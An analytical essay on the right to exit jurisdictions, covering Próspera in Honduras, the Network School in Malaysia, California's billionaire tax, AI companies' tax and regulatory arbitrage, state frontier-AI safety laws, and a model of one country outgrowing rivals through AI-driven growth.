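States now claim almost all habitable land, so people who want to found a new jurisdiction usually have to do it inside an existing state. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has got further than most such projects. An American company runs it for profit, much as Moldbug imagined companies running the realms of Patchwork, except that Honduras remains sovereign.

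### A zone with its own law

Honduras's Supreme Court struck down an early version of the zones law in 2012. Congress then removed four of the judges who had ruled against the law. Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Congress, oversaw the removal, according to the Honduran news site Criterio.hn. In 2013 Congress amended the constitution and passed a new law for Employment and Economic Development Zones, or ZEDEs. Hernández later became president of Honduras, and in March 2024 a US court convicted him of drug trafficking (The Intercept, 2024). This history has made it easy for opponents to call the zones illegitimate.

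The law let each zone write its own regulations, set and keep its own taxes, and run its own customs, ports, schools and health system. A national committee supervised the zones, which legally remained part of Honduras. The *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), a legal pleading by Honduras Próspera Inc., the company behind Próspera, describes how Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born former investment banker, and Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur, formed the company in 2017 and won approval for their first piece of land that December. They gave the zone low taxes, a bill of rights and a legal system based on common law, and an affiliated company offers arbitration. Honduras Próspera charges fees for governing and makes money from land, so it should profit when people want to live there.

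Everyone who enters has to accept an "Agreement of Coexistence", meant to make clear that local laws may differ from those elsewhere in Honduras. Full residency costs $130 a year, according to Próspera. Leaving is easy, because the rest of Roatán is just outside and Honduras has strong reasons to stop a private company from holding people there. In this respect, residents are much like those of an American suburb. Honduras, which guarantees their ability to leave, has itself been the greater danger to the zone.

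### How many people are there

By July 2025 Próspera had registered 1,027 acres of land and more than 300 companies and other legal entities. It is unclear how many people live there. The company's chart of residencies has a scale that stops at 1,600, and it includes people who have only registered online, some of them for free. The number living in the zone is probably much smaller, compared with 13,000 in Tiebout's imaginary beach town.

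More people work in the zones than live in them. Jorge Colindres, Próspera's chief executive officer under the zones law, said in 2024 that the country's three zones had more than 3,000 workers. The pleading also quotes a local newspaper report that 40% of Crawfish Rock, a neighbouring village of just over 400 people, worked in Próspera and that their work brought in more than $200,000 a year. That is about $1,250 per worker, so either many of the jobs were occasional or one of the figures is wrong.

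Próspera is too small to put much competitive pressure on the government of more than ten million Hondurans. Businesses can register there without anyone moving house, which makes it easier for them to exit, but 300 entities are a small part of the Honduran economy. So far, the zone provides better evidence about whether a new jurisdiction can survive than about whether it makes its host govern better.

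### Repeal without closure

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the zones law and voted to remove the zones from the constitution. But a constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds vote in two successive sessions, and the second vote never took place.

The repealed law also guaranteed existing investors their rights for at least ten years after any repeal, but the company claims fifty years. Honduras had signed a treaty promising Kuwaiti investors fifty years of stability in the zones, and its trade agreement with the United States entitles American investors to treatment as good as that given to investors from any other country. Próspera's American owners argue that the promise to Kuwaiti investors therefore covers them too.

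In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones' whole legal basis unconstitutional. It applied the ruling retroactively, which it acknowledged had no precedent in Honduran history. The company says Castro's government had packed the court. That complaint may be justified, but the zones owed their existence to an earlier purge of judges. Colindres called the ruling void and Próspera stayed open, though its website warned of the risk of "violence, property damage, expropriation".

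Honduran voters then changed the government again, and President Nasry Asfura, who took office in January 2026, belongs to the party that created the zones. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, a hostile editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, reports that Asfura's economic development minister signed an agreement on 17 July recognising Próspera as a go-between for foreign investors. Pineda objected that the zone planned to expand on Garífuna land without consulting the Garífuna people, and that its growth would use up scarce water and energy. The right to leave the zone does not protect people outside it from such spillovers.

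The court's ruling still stands. Cruz wrote in September, in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026), that the zones "remain legally void". That month the office that represents the Honduran state in legal matters filed a complaint against two people linked to Próspera, and Próspera responded by proposing talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The head of the National Anti-Corruption Council had also called for talks. By October, opponents were protesting against what Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026) described as a new drive to privatise parts of the country. In late 2026 Próspera is therefore operating on a legal basis that the country's highest court has rejected, and some parts of the state treat it as a partner while others treat it as a suspect.

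### What the treaty claim can do

In December 2022 the company and two affiliates took Honduras to ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. In their October 2025 pleading, they ask for the zone's rights to be restored or, failing that, for $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for moral damages. News reports usually put the claim at about $10.8 billion, a figure that IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) repeated in April. The amount in the pleading is about 15% of that, but still roughly $150 for every Honduran.

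Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but this did not end the case, and Asfura signed the convention again in March 2026. The tribunal has rejected Honduras's argument that the companies should have gone to the Honduran courts first. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), it also refused to hear Honduras's other objections separately from the main case. One of these is that the founders never established Próspera lawfully, even under the zones law. The tribunal has not yet decided the case.

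Under a treaty like this, a government that turns against investors risks having to pay them. If it thinks they have an even chance of winning $1.63 billion, its expected cost is $815 million. Some evidence suggests that the claim made Honduras more cautious. In 2023 Luis Redondo, the speaker of Congress, said the missing second vote was part of a strategy prompted by "actions abroad". The company says he didn't have the votes. Both accounts could be partly true.

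The threat of a compensation claim deters a host state most before it acts. Honduras may already owe money for the repeal, so closing the zone would add less to its bill than the full amount claimed. The claim's remaining use is in bargaining, since restoring the zone's rights could reduce what Honduras has to pay.

Treaty protection also depends on other states. ICSID members must enforce an award of money as if it were a judgment of their own courts, but they don't have to enforce an order to give a zone back its powers. A country with little property abroad can delay paying, and one powerful enough to frighten other governments could ignore the award. The right to sue belongs to the American investors, so a Honduran who lives or works in Próspera can't use the trade agreement against Honduras and would depend on the companies to defend the zone.

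### A republic on a reef

The founders of the Republic of Minerva tried to create a new country without a host state. The Minerva Reefs lie in the Pacific, more than 400 kilometres south-west of Tonga's main island, and the sea used to cover them at high tide. A group led by Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, brought in sand to build up some dry land, and in January 1972 declared a republic with no taxes and no welfare state.

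Tonga claimed the reefs that June. King Taufa'ahau Tupou IV went with an expedition that pulled down the republic's flag, and neighbouring states accepted Tonga's claim in September. Tonga had fewer than 100,000 people and hardly any armed forces, but Minerva had no armed forces, no treaty to invoke and no foreign government willing to take its side. Other states had left the reefs alone because they were of little use, but that changed when somebody tried to turn them into a country.

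### The network state and the Network School

In his 2022 book *The Network State*, Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proposes forming a community online before acquiring land. The community first learns to act together and raise money. It then acquires houses, campuses and eventually towns in many countries, links them into one society and seeks diplomatic recognition. No single host country could destroy such a society, because most of it would be in other countries.

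In 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School, a community for technology workers, in Forest City. Forest City, a development on artificial islands in the Malaysian state of Johor, had become known as a ghost town. The arrangement seems to have suited both sides at first. Local people told CNA that the school had been good for business (*Forest City's Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold*, 2026).

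In July 2026, social media users claimed that Israelis were attending the Network School on passports from other countries. Malaysia bars Israeli citizens from entering. On 15 July, Mustaffa (2026), in *Israeli citizen claims rock Network School in Johor's Forest City*, reported that the authorities were investigating and that there were calls for deportations. Srinivasan dismissed the claims as a fake story by internet trolls. By 17 July he had suspended a planned expansion worth 500 million ringgit (about $122 million) and asked to meet the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Malaysiakini's headline, *'Give us assurances or lose our capital'* (2026), is a fairly good summary of his threat.

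Four days later, Johor's chief minister announced that the school had lost its business licence after an investigation into alleged immigration offences, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026). The threat to leave had failed. The suspended investment was large for the school but only about one eight-hundredth of Forest City's $100 billion price tag, and backing down over Israel would have been politically damaging. Mokhtar (2026), in *Network School latest in long line of Forest City setbacks*, argued that the affair undermined investors' confidence in Malaysia. But a host can have other options too. Within about three weeks, a Malaysian cryptocurrency businessman was considering a technology campus at Forest City, according to The Business Times' *Crypto boss eyes second act for Malaysia’s US$100 billion Forest City* (2026).

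### What the host still controls

Critics usually object that such projects never really leave their host states, because they depend on them for land, electricity, courts and defence. The economist Paul Romer, who once promoted new cities with their own rules as a way to help poor countries develop, said in Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* that Próspera was "like a gated community". He thought its founders were living in a fantasy of being free from government.

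Próspera's own pleading supports much of this. The company says a Honduran bank froze a subsidiary's accounts in 2022, allegedly under pressure from the regulator. The tax authority stopped processing tax numbers for companies registered in the zone, which made it harder for them to bank. The customs service stopped cooperating, though it still accepted Próspera's payments, and a factory in the zone could no longer import some of its materials or sell abroad. In October 2024 police and municipal officials chained the gates of a building and demanded local taxes. The company has an interest in making the harassment sound serious, but if even half of its account is accurate, Honduras could do a great deal of damage without closing anything.

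A project that depends on its host state can still have some protection from it. Próspera has survived more than four years of legal and political attack. The treaty probably helped, as did the friendliness of the United States, whose State Department listed the court's ruling among investors' concerns in Honduras in 2025. Honduran politics may have mattered more. Castro could not get her amendment through Congress, and the next president was friendlier. Próspera's founders wanted to replace politics with a contract, but they have depended on elections in which few of their foreign investors and online residents can vote.

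The Network School was much easier to move than Próspera, but it still lost its licence within a week of the first reports. Being able to leave limits what a community loses when it is expelled, but it does little to prevent expulsion. Until July 2026 the school had relied mainly on being welcome, or at least on few people objecting to it.

### Moving to another host

Defenders can reply that a community expelled from one country can offer itself to other governments if it has skilled members and money, and that each host should treat it better because of this. The argument is sound within limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community is worth 100 a year to country A and 80 to country B. If no country would take the community, its members would go home, so they need concessions worth at least 10 to make staying together worthwhile.

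| Countries able to bid | What A must offer to get the community |
|---|---|
| A alone | just over 10 |
| A and B | just over 80 |
| A, B and five more like B | just over 80 |
| A, while a stronger power forbids the others to bid | just over 10 |
| None, because the stronger power forbids A as well | no offer |

One serious rival to A provides most of the protection the community can get from competition, and five more add almost nothing unless some of them drop out. The bidders must decide independently, because seven countries that all take instructions from one power offer the community no more protection than that power allows.

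The community's bargaining position also weakens once it has settled. If moving to B would mean abandoning buildings worth 30 a year, A can cut its concessions from 80 to about 50 before the community would gain by leaving. The economist Raymond Vernon called this problem, familiar to foreign mining companies, the "obsolescing bargain". A community can avoid it by renting rooms and working on laptops, but then the host loses little if the community leaves. Srinivasan tried to solve this by threatening to withhold future spending, which is probably the best threat a mobile community has.

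Moving can free a community from a dispute with its host if other countries have different rules. Most countries do not share Malaysia's ban on Israelis, so the Network School need not have faced the same dispute abroad. But many governments might object to a community that sold untested medical treatments or helped people avoid tax. A dominant power could also pressure governments that did not object themselves, by threatening to cut off their trade, their military protection or the AI systems they had come to rely on.

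The Huguenots' escape supports the defenders' case, because Louis XIV could not stop Brandenburg, England and the Netherlands from taking them in. But the Duchy of Savoy was weaker and bordered France. In 1686, under pressure from Louis, its duke outlawed the Protestant worship of the Waldensians, who had lived in his Alpine valleys for centuries. French troops helped him drive them out.

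## AI companies choosing where to be taxed and regulated

Próspera and the Network School were weaker than their hosts. A large AI company can be stronger than its host, because the company and its owners may pay billions of dollars in tax that the government would lose if they left. The right to leave then protects people who are already powerful, sometimes at the expense of those who stay.

### How many high earners move

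*Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) reviews about a dozen studies of whether people move to avoid income tax. Such studies usually express the answer as a mobility elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of people living somewhere when the share of income they keep after tax rises by 1%. If a country cuts its top rate from 50% to 45%, high earners keep 10% more of their income. With an elasticity of 1.6, the number of high earners living there would rise by 16%.

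That figure comes from Denmark, which in the early 1990s offered highly paid foreigners a flat income tax of 30% for up to three years. The normal top rate was 68%. To qualify, a foreigner had to earn about enough to be in the top 1%. For ten years before the reform, the number of foreigners above that threshold had risen and fallen in step with the number just below it. After the reform, the number above more than doubled relative to the number just below. In sport and entertainment, it rose more than fivefold.

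Danes living abroad could use the same scheme, but hardly any came home for it, and their migration elasticity was only 0.02. The elasticity for foreigners is higher partly because fewer of them live in the country to begin with, so the same number of arrivals is a larger percentage increase. American inventors respond strongly to differences between state taxes, but one study found an elasticity of only 0.1 for American millionaires.

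If people respond to tax only by moving, the rate that raises the most money from a group with elasticity *η* is

1 / (1 + *η*)

This formula gives a rate of 38% for Denmark's highly paid foreigners and 98% for Danes. Real rates have to be lower, because people also respond to tax by working less or hiding income. Kleven and colleagues add that small jurisdictions are easier to leave, and that the elasticity falls towards zero as a jurisdiction grows to cover the whole world economy. When nobody can leave, the formula gives a rate of 100%, because exit is the only limit on the tax in this model.

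By 2020 eight European countries had special low tax rates for foreign workers, much as Brandenburg had exempted the Huguenots from taxes that natives still paid. But ordinary top rates fell around the 1980s and then stayed fairly flat for two or three decades, and Kleven and colleagues saw no clear race to the bottom. Wealth is probably harder to tax than wages because it can move without its owner. Kleven and colleagues cite research that matched leaked records from a Swiss bank and a Panamanian law firm with Scandinavian wealth records, and estimated that the richest 0.01% evade about a quarter of their tax by holding assets abroad.

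### California's tax on billionaires

In October 2025 a healthcare workers' union proposed a one-time tax on California's billionaires. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026 would owe 5% of their net worth, excluding real estate and pensions. They could spread the payments over five years for an extra charge. Most of the money would go to healthcare.

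The residence date came about three months after the proposal and ten months before the vote, so anyone who wanted to avoid the tax by moving had to leave without knowing whether it would pass. Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, counted six of the state's 214 billionaires who had reportedly done so. Four had made their money in technology: Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the investor Peter Thiel, and the former Uber head Travis Kalanick. Another was the film director Steven Spielberg, whose representative said he had long planned to move nearer his family.

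Six of the billionaires left, fewer than 3%, which fits the evidence that rich people seldom move for tax reasons. But those six would have owed about $27 billion, roughly a quarter of what the union expected to raise. When a few people hold most of the wealth, even an ordinary rate of departure can sharply reduce tax revenue.

Leaving also cost them little. According to Lake (2026), in *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California*, Page spent $173 million on two houses in Miami, which he still owns. That is about 1% of the tax he would have owed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, stayed and said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax.

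Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, was still a California resident on the residency deadline for the proposed billionaire tax. He had threatened to leave if voters approved the tax, according to an October 2026 company filing reported in CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says*. He then agreed to stay for eight years as part of a plan by Meta's board to create new shares that he could sell to pay the tax. Gerut (2026) explained in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that the new shares would raise money without diluting his control. His threat won this concession from the board but nothing from the state. Leaving after the vote would not have spared him the one-time tax, though it would have cost California some of his later taxes.

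Economists disagreed about how much the tax would raise. Boll, Saez and Zucman, in *California Billionaires*, estimated about $100 billion, with fairly small losses of income tax. A report from Cal State Fullerton gives reasons for expecting little avoidance: the residence date had already passed, 72% of the wealth was in publicly traded shares, and the state could audit all 200 or so taxpayers individually. Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, estimated about $30 billion. They calculated that departures had already removed 28.6% of the tax base, and they allowed for the chance that courts would strike down part of the rest. They also estimated that California would end up $38.9 billion worse off because it would permanently lose income tax from people who left.

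Their point about the shrinking base is well supported, but the overall loss is more doubtful. For California to end up that much worse off, the lost income tax would have to be worth about $69 billion today. Jaros and Rauh estimate that all the state's billionaires together pay $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion a year. If those who left accounted for 28.6% of that, the state would lose at most $1.7 billion a year, and at a constant rate the losses would take more than forty years to reach $69 billion. The result depends on losses that keep growing or on many more people leaving. Page and Brin also seem to have paid little income tax relative to their wealth. Boll and colleagues find that the four richest technology owners pay about 0.04% of their wealth a year, and at that rate the two founders' $500 billion would bring in around $200 million. Their departure reduced the potential revenue from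 the proposed wealth tax far more than it reduced revenue from the existing income tax.

In November 2026 voters rejected the tax, Proposition 40, by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent but less than 2% of even Jaros and Rauh's estimate of the revenue. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets and which only another vote can undo. Billionaires had put it on the ballot as a countermeasure (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*).

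Brin gave large sums to the campaign after leaving the state. Someone with enough money can still influence politics in a place they have left, unlike Hirschman's emigrants, who lost their voice there when they left. The threat of exit also mattered in the campaign, because opponents warned that billionaires would take their tax payments elsewhere. It is hard to say how many votes that warning changed, since the state's fairly popular Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed the tax.

 

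States can still tax high incomes. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that in the same election, Californians extended higher rates on incomes above $371,000 and Washington state voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million.

### If more income comes from things that move

Governments can tax wages heavily because most workers stay where they are. If AI does more of the work, a larger share of income will go to the owners of companies, chips and software, who can move much of it abroad on paper. The formula above roughly estimates the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages have an elasticity of 0.1 and profits an elasticity of 2, and that a government taxes both at the same rate.

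| Wages as a share of income | Average elasticity | Rate that raises the most money |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.67 | 60% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 41% |

The government could instead tax wages and profits separately, at 91% and 33%. This would raise more money, but workers would pay much more of it because they can't leave. Land can't be moved either, so a tax on land would avoid the problem. Workers would be worse off if a government no longer relied on them for revenue at all, but that is a separate danger.

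Some of the capital behind AI, such as data centres, is hard to move. Once a company has built a data centre, the host government can impose worse terms, as governments have done with mines, a problem known as the obsolescing bargain. But the company can still move its profits by assigning the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the other subsidiaries for using them. The sums involved are already large. Boll and colleagues report that the wealth of California's billionaires grew by 144% between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to the AI boom.

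### A floor under tax competition

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, led the talks. The minimum applies separately to a company's profits in each country. Suppose a company makes a profit of €100 in a tax haven that charges 5%. The country where the company has its headquarters can collect the missing €10, and if it doesn't, other countries where the company operates may do so. The company pays €15 either way, so the haven has a reason to raise its own rate to 15% and keep the money.

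This limits competition without ending it. Countries can still undercut each other down to 15%, and they can offer subsidies. The rules exempt a modest return on local staff and buildings, so countries can also compete for companies' actual operations. The rules apply to companies, not individuals, so they would not have affected Page's move to Florida.

The agreement depended on the support of the strongest country, the United States, and lost it. In 2025 the United States considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied these rules to American companies. It dropped the idea after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt those companies from the parts of the system that let one country collect tax on profits earned in another. The wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. American companies still owe 15% where the local government has its own top-up tax,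 as Ireland does. The United States also has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it applies mainly to the worldwide total, so a company can offset low tax in one country with high tax in another. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the 15% minimum is weaker for them than for their foreign rivals.

Someone who distrusts governments may not regret this, since a minimum tax is an open agreement between states not to undercut one another, like the cartel in Acharya and Lee's model. But the exit it restricts is mostly the movement of profits on paper. Ordinary residents can't assign their wages to a subsidiary in Bermuda, and when profits disappear from a country's tax base, those residents either pay more tax or receive less from the government.

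### Safety rules in three states

AI companies can also look for lighter regulation. In the United States, the states have led in regulating frontier models, the most capable ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting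 in 2028.

So far the states have not competed to be lax. Each new law has copied much of the last one and added something stricter.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and called for a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In November 2026 California's law was still in force and New York was registering developers for the following year.

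An override's effect on residents would depend on what replaces the state laws. A strict national standard would reduce the damage that one state's leniency can do to the others. If Congress removed the state rules without replacing them, residents could no longer get better protection by moving to another state. Companies have their own reasons for wanting one rule. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies have to balance the risk of arbitrage, where firms exploit the most convenient rules, against the risk of fragmentation, where firms must comply with many different ones. He expects this to encourage agreements among groups of like-minded countries, although national interests will hinder them.

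### Why moving the office doesn't help

Page and Brin moved to avoid a tax, but no leading AI developer seems to have moved its headquarters to escape these safety laws. Companies have mainly made threats. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Newsom vetoed the bill, citing other reasons, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. A threat to leave can therefore succeed, or at least appear to, without anyone leaving.

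California's wealth tax depended on where people lived, so they could avoid it by leaving the state. A safety law can apply to anyone who offers a model to a state's residents, as New York's does, and a company can't avoid such a law by moving its office. Suppose sales in the state earn a company 100 a year and complying with the law costs 2. If the company moves its headquarters to Nevada, it still has to spend the 2. It can escape the law only by giving up its customers in the state, which saves 2 and loses 100. The company may follow the strict rule everywhere, since one set of procedures is often cheaper than several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because the European Union's rules often spread this way.

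Governments can tax companies on the same principle. California already taxes most companies' profits according to the share of their sales made in the state, so Google's corporate tax bill there does not depend much on where its executives work.

But the method has limits. A company may keep its most dangerous model for internal research and never sell it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it in a state where the developer has no business to lose. Some companies have also been willing to give up part of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. Most importantly, the law works because the company wants the state's customers more than they need the company. If a state's hospitals and tax office could no longer function without one company's AI, that company could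 credibly threaten to withdraw.

### Ten regions and one risky project

Even a region with good rules is still exposed to its neighbours' choices. Suppose hosting a risky AI project earns a region 10, and the project causes expected harm of 30, shared equally by the host and nine other regions. The host bears 3 of the harm, so it gains 7 overall. The other nine lose 3 each, so the ten regions together lose 20.

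If all ten regions host a project, each earns 10 and suffers 30 in harm, for a net loss of 20. No region can improve its position by refusing alone. A region that refused while the other nine went ahead would avoid 3 in harm but give up 10 in earnings, for a net loss of 27.

In general, a project that earns *B* and causes harm *H* across *n* regions is worth hosting for one region if *B* > *H*/*n*, but worth having for all of them only if *B* > *H*. The number of regions makes a large difference:

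| Regions sharing the harm | Harm to the host | Host's net gain | Net result for all regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | 15 | −5 | −20 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | −20 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 9.7 | −20 |

Any one of a hundred regions would accept the project, but if there were only two, both would reject it. Tiebout's theory needs many jurisdictions to give residents plenty of choice, but with spillovers of this kind, each jurisdiction becomes more reckless as their number grows.

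The right to leave makes things worse at first. When only one region hosts a project, its residents are 7 better off and everyone else is 3 worse off, so people have a reason to move to the region creating the risk. Once all ten regions have a project, there is nowhere safer to go. The harm reduces what residents get at home, *b*, and their outside option, *u*, by the same amount, which leaves the extraction limit unchanged. The government that permitted the project therefore faces no pressure from departures.

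The regions might try to pay each other to refuse projects. The nine neighbours of a single host lose 27 between them, so they could offer it 15 to cancel the project and everyone would gain. But each neighbour would prefer the others to pay, and the payment would give every other region a reason to announce its own project.

### Rules as experiments

Defenders of competing rules reply that nobody yet knows how to regulate AI well, so a single rule could impose the same mistake on everyone. If states try different approaches, people can see which ones work. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu quotes the best-known version of this argument, Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis's praise for states that try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

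Brandeis's condition holds for many of the harms AI causes. If one state lets driverless taxis operate freely and another restricts them, the crashes happen in the state that allowed them, and both can compare the figures after a year or two. The harms from software that unfairly rejects job applicants, or from chatbots that harm children, are also frequent enough to count and mostly stay within the state whose rules permitted them. A state that gets its rules wrong can change them, and families can move away in the meantime.

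A model that helped someone start a pandemic, or that escaped its developer's control, would harm people in strict and lenient states alike, so comparing the two would reveal little about whose rules were better, and any lesson might come too late to use. The comparison can also mislead before any disaster happens. If five lenient regions each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, there is a 78% chance that none of them will have one within five years. The lenient regions would then look richer than the strict ones and just as safe.

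Competing rules can still help with rare disasters if they produce information about near misses. New York's 72-hour deadline may produce better incident reports than California's 15-day deadline, or only more hurried ones. Illinois's audits may find problems that companies' own frameworks missed. States can learn from each other's results without waiting for a catastrophe.

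## A country or company that outgrows all its rivals

A country with a big enough lead in AI might stop the right to leave from protecting people without taking its neighbours' land, as Napoleon's allies did, or building a wall, as East Germany did. In Forethought's 2025 analysis of this possibility, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that such a country could become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. Its rivals could keep their laws and open borders, and might even get richer. Davidson calls the argument speculative, and it does not consider that other countries might go to war rather than be outgrown.

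### Growth that speeds up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same, so one that is eight times as large as the other today will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do practically all the work people can do, including physical work through robots. An economy can't quickly turn extra income into more people, but it could use that income to buy chips and robots, which would produce more income. Growth would then keep getting faster. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

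The equation for output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. It follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is *k* times its output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, its rivals have 40 between them, and *k* is 0.001.

| Year | Leader's output | Rivals' output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Rivals' growth rate |
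|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% | 10% |

The rivals' output rises two and a half times in 15 years, which is strong growth by ordinary standards, but their share of the total falls from 40% to 14%. Most of that shift happens in the last five years. After ten years the leader's share has risen by only nine percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a long boom.

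The equation can't hold forever, because it gives the leader infinite output after 16.7 years. Growth has to slow eventually, and the leader's final share depends on when. Davidson estimates output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He thinks the most advanced technology possible might allow output to double in weeks.

### The cost of going it alone

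The first objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade freely behave more like one large economy, so the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow everyone else.

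That is a lot, but Davidson finds it plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from 25% to about 70%. (The eightfold rise here applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73% of the total.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

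Even a leader with more than half of total output grows more slowly if it refuses to trade. In the example, suppose the leader and its rivals instead grow as a single economy of 100 and keep their shares. The leader then reaches an output of 600 after nine years instead of 15, but the rivals reach 400 instead of 100. Refusing to trade therefore delays the leader by six years, and its only benefit is to keep the rivals small. A government that cared only about its own people's income would keep trading.

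No country can make everything it needs, either. The most advanced chip factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and on many other specialised foreign suppliers. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a favourable trade deal.

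This reply relies on the assumption that everyone suffers equally. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, while its rivals' output fell by only one-third, from 40 to 27, the leader would no longer have a majority of total output. A small country that makes something indispensable has some protection as long as the leader cannot replace it.

### Copying the leader

Davidson's most serious doubt concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by trade, copying or theft. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 gave other developers clues about how to build something similar, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on American training methods for its R1 model. Competitors can also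 buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Suppose American companies develop AGI. It would be most valuable combined with factories, machines, raw materials and workers, and most of those are abroad. An American AI system might therefore teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit. A single company could charge much more, but the robots would still be in Germany.

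To prevent this, the leader's government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks that would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and that many Americans would object to making everyone poorer, including themselves, to dominate other democracies. He can imagine such a ban if a small group seized control of the state, but considers it most likely if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries, building on their existing restrictions on AI chip exports. A bloc led by China might do the same. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would be strong enough to stop a determined leader.

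### Who is excluded next

The last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

They might also join anyway, as people join coups despite the risk that the next coup will remove them. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or its members could use AI to make binding promises never to split. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds ideology and government power the most convincing of these answers.

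Some of these answers weaken the right to leave. Members that bind themselves never to split give up their own right to leave just as the world outside the bloc is becoming too poor to be worth leaving for. The German princes who accepted Napoleon's protection also seem to have worried less about precedent than one would expect from the objection.

Even a very large lead might be temporary. Once the leader had made nearly all the discoveries there were to make, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system would keep its share after the technology had spread. It is less clear whether a country with only 60% of output could take nearly everything. That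 would depend on how much it helped to get there first and whether others tried to stop it.

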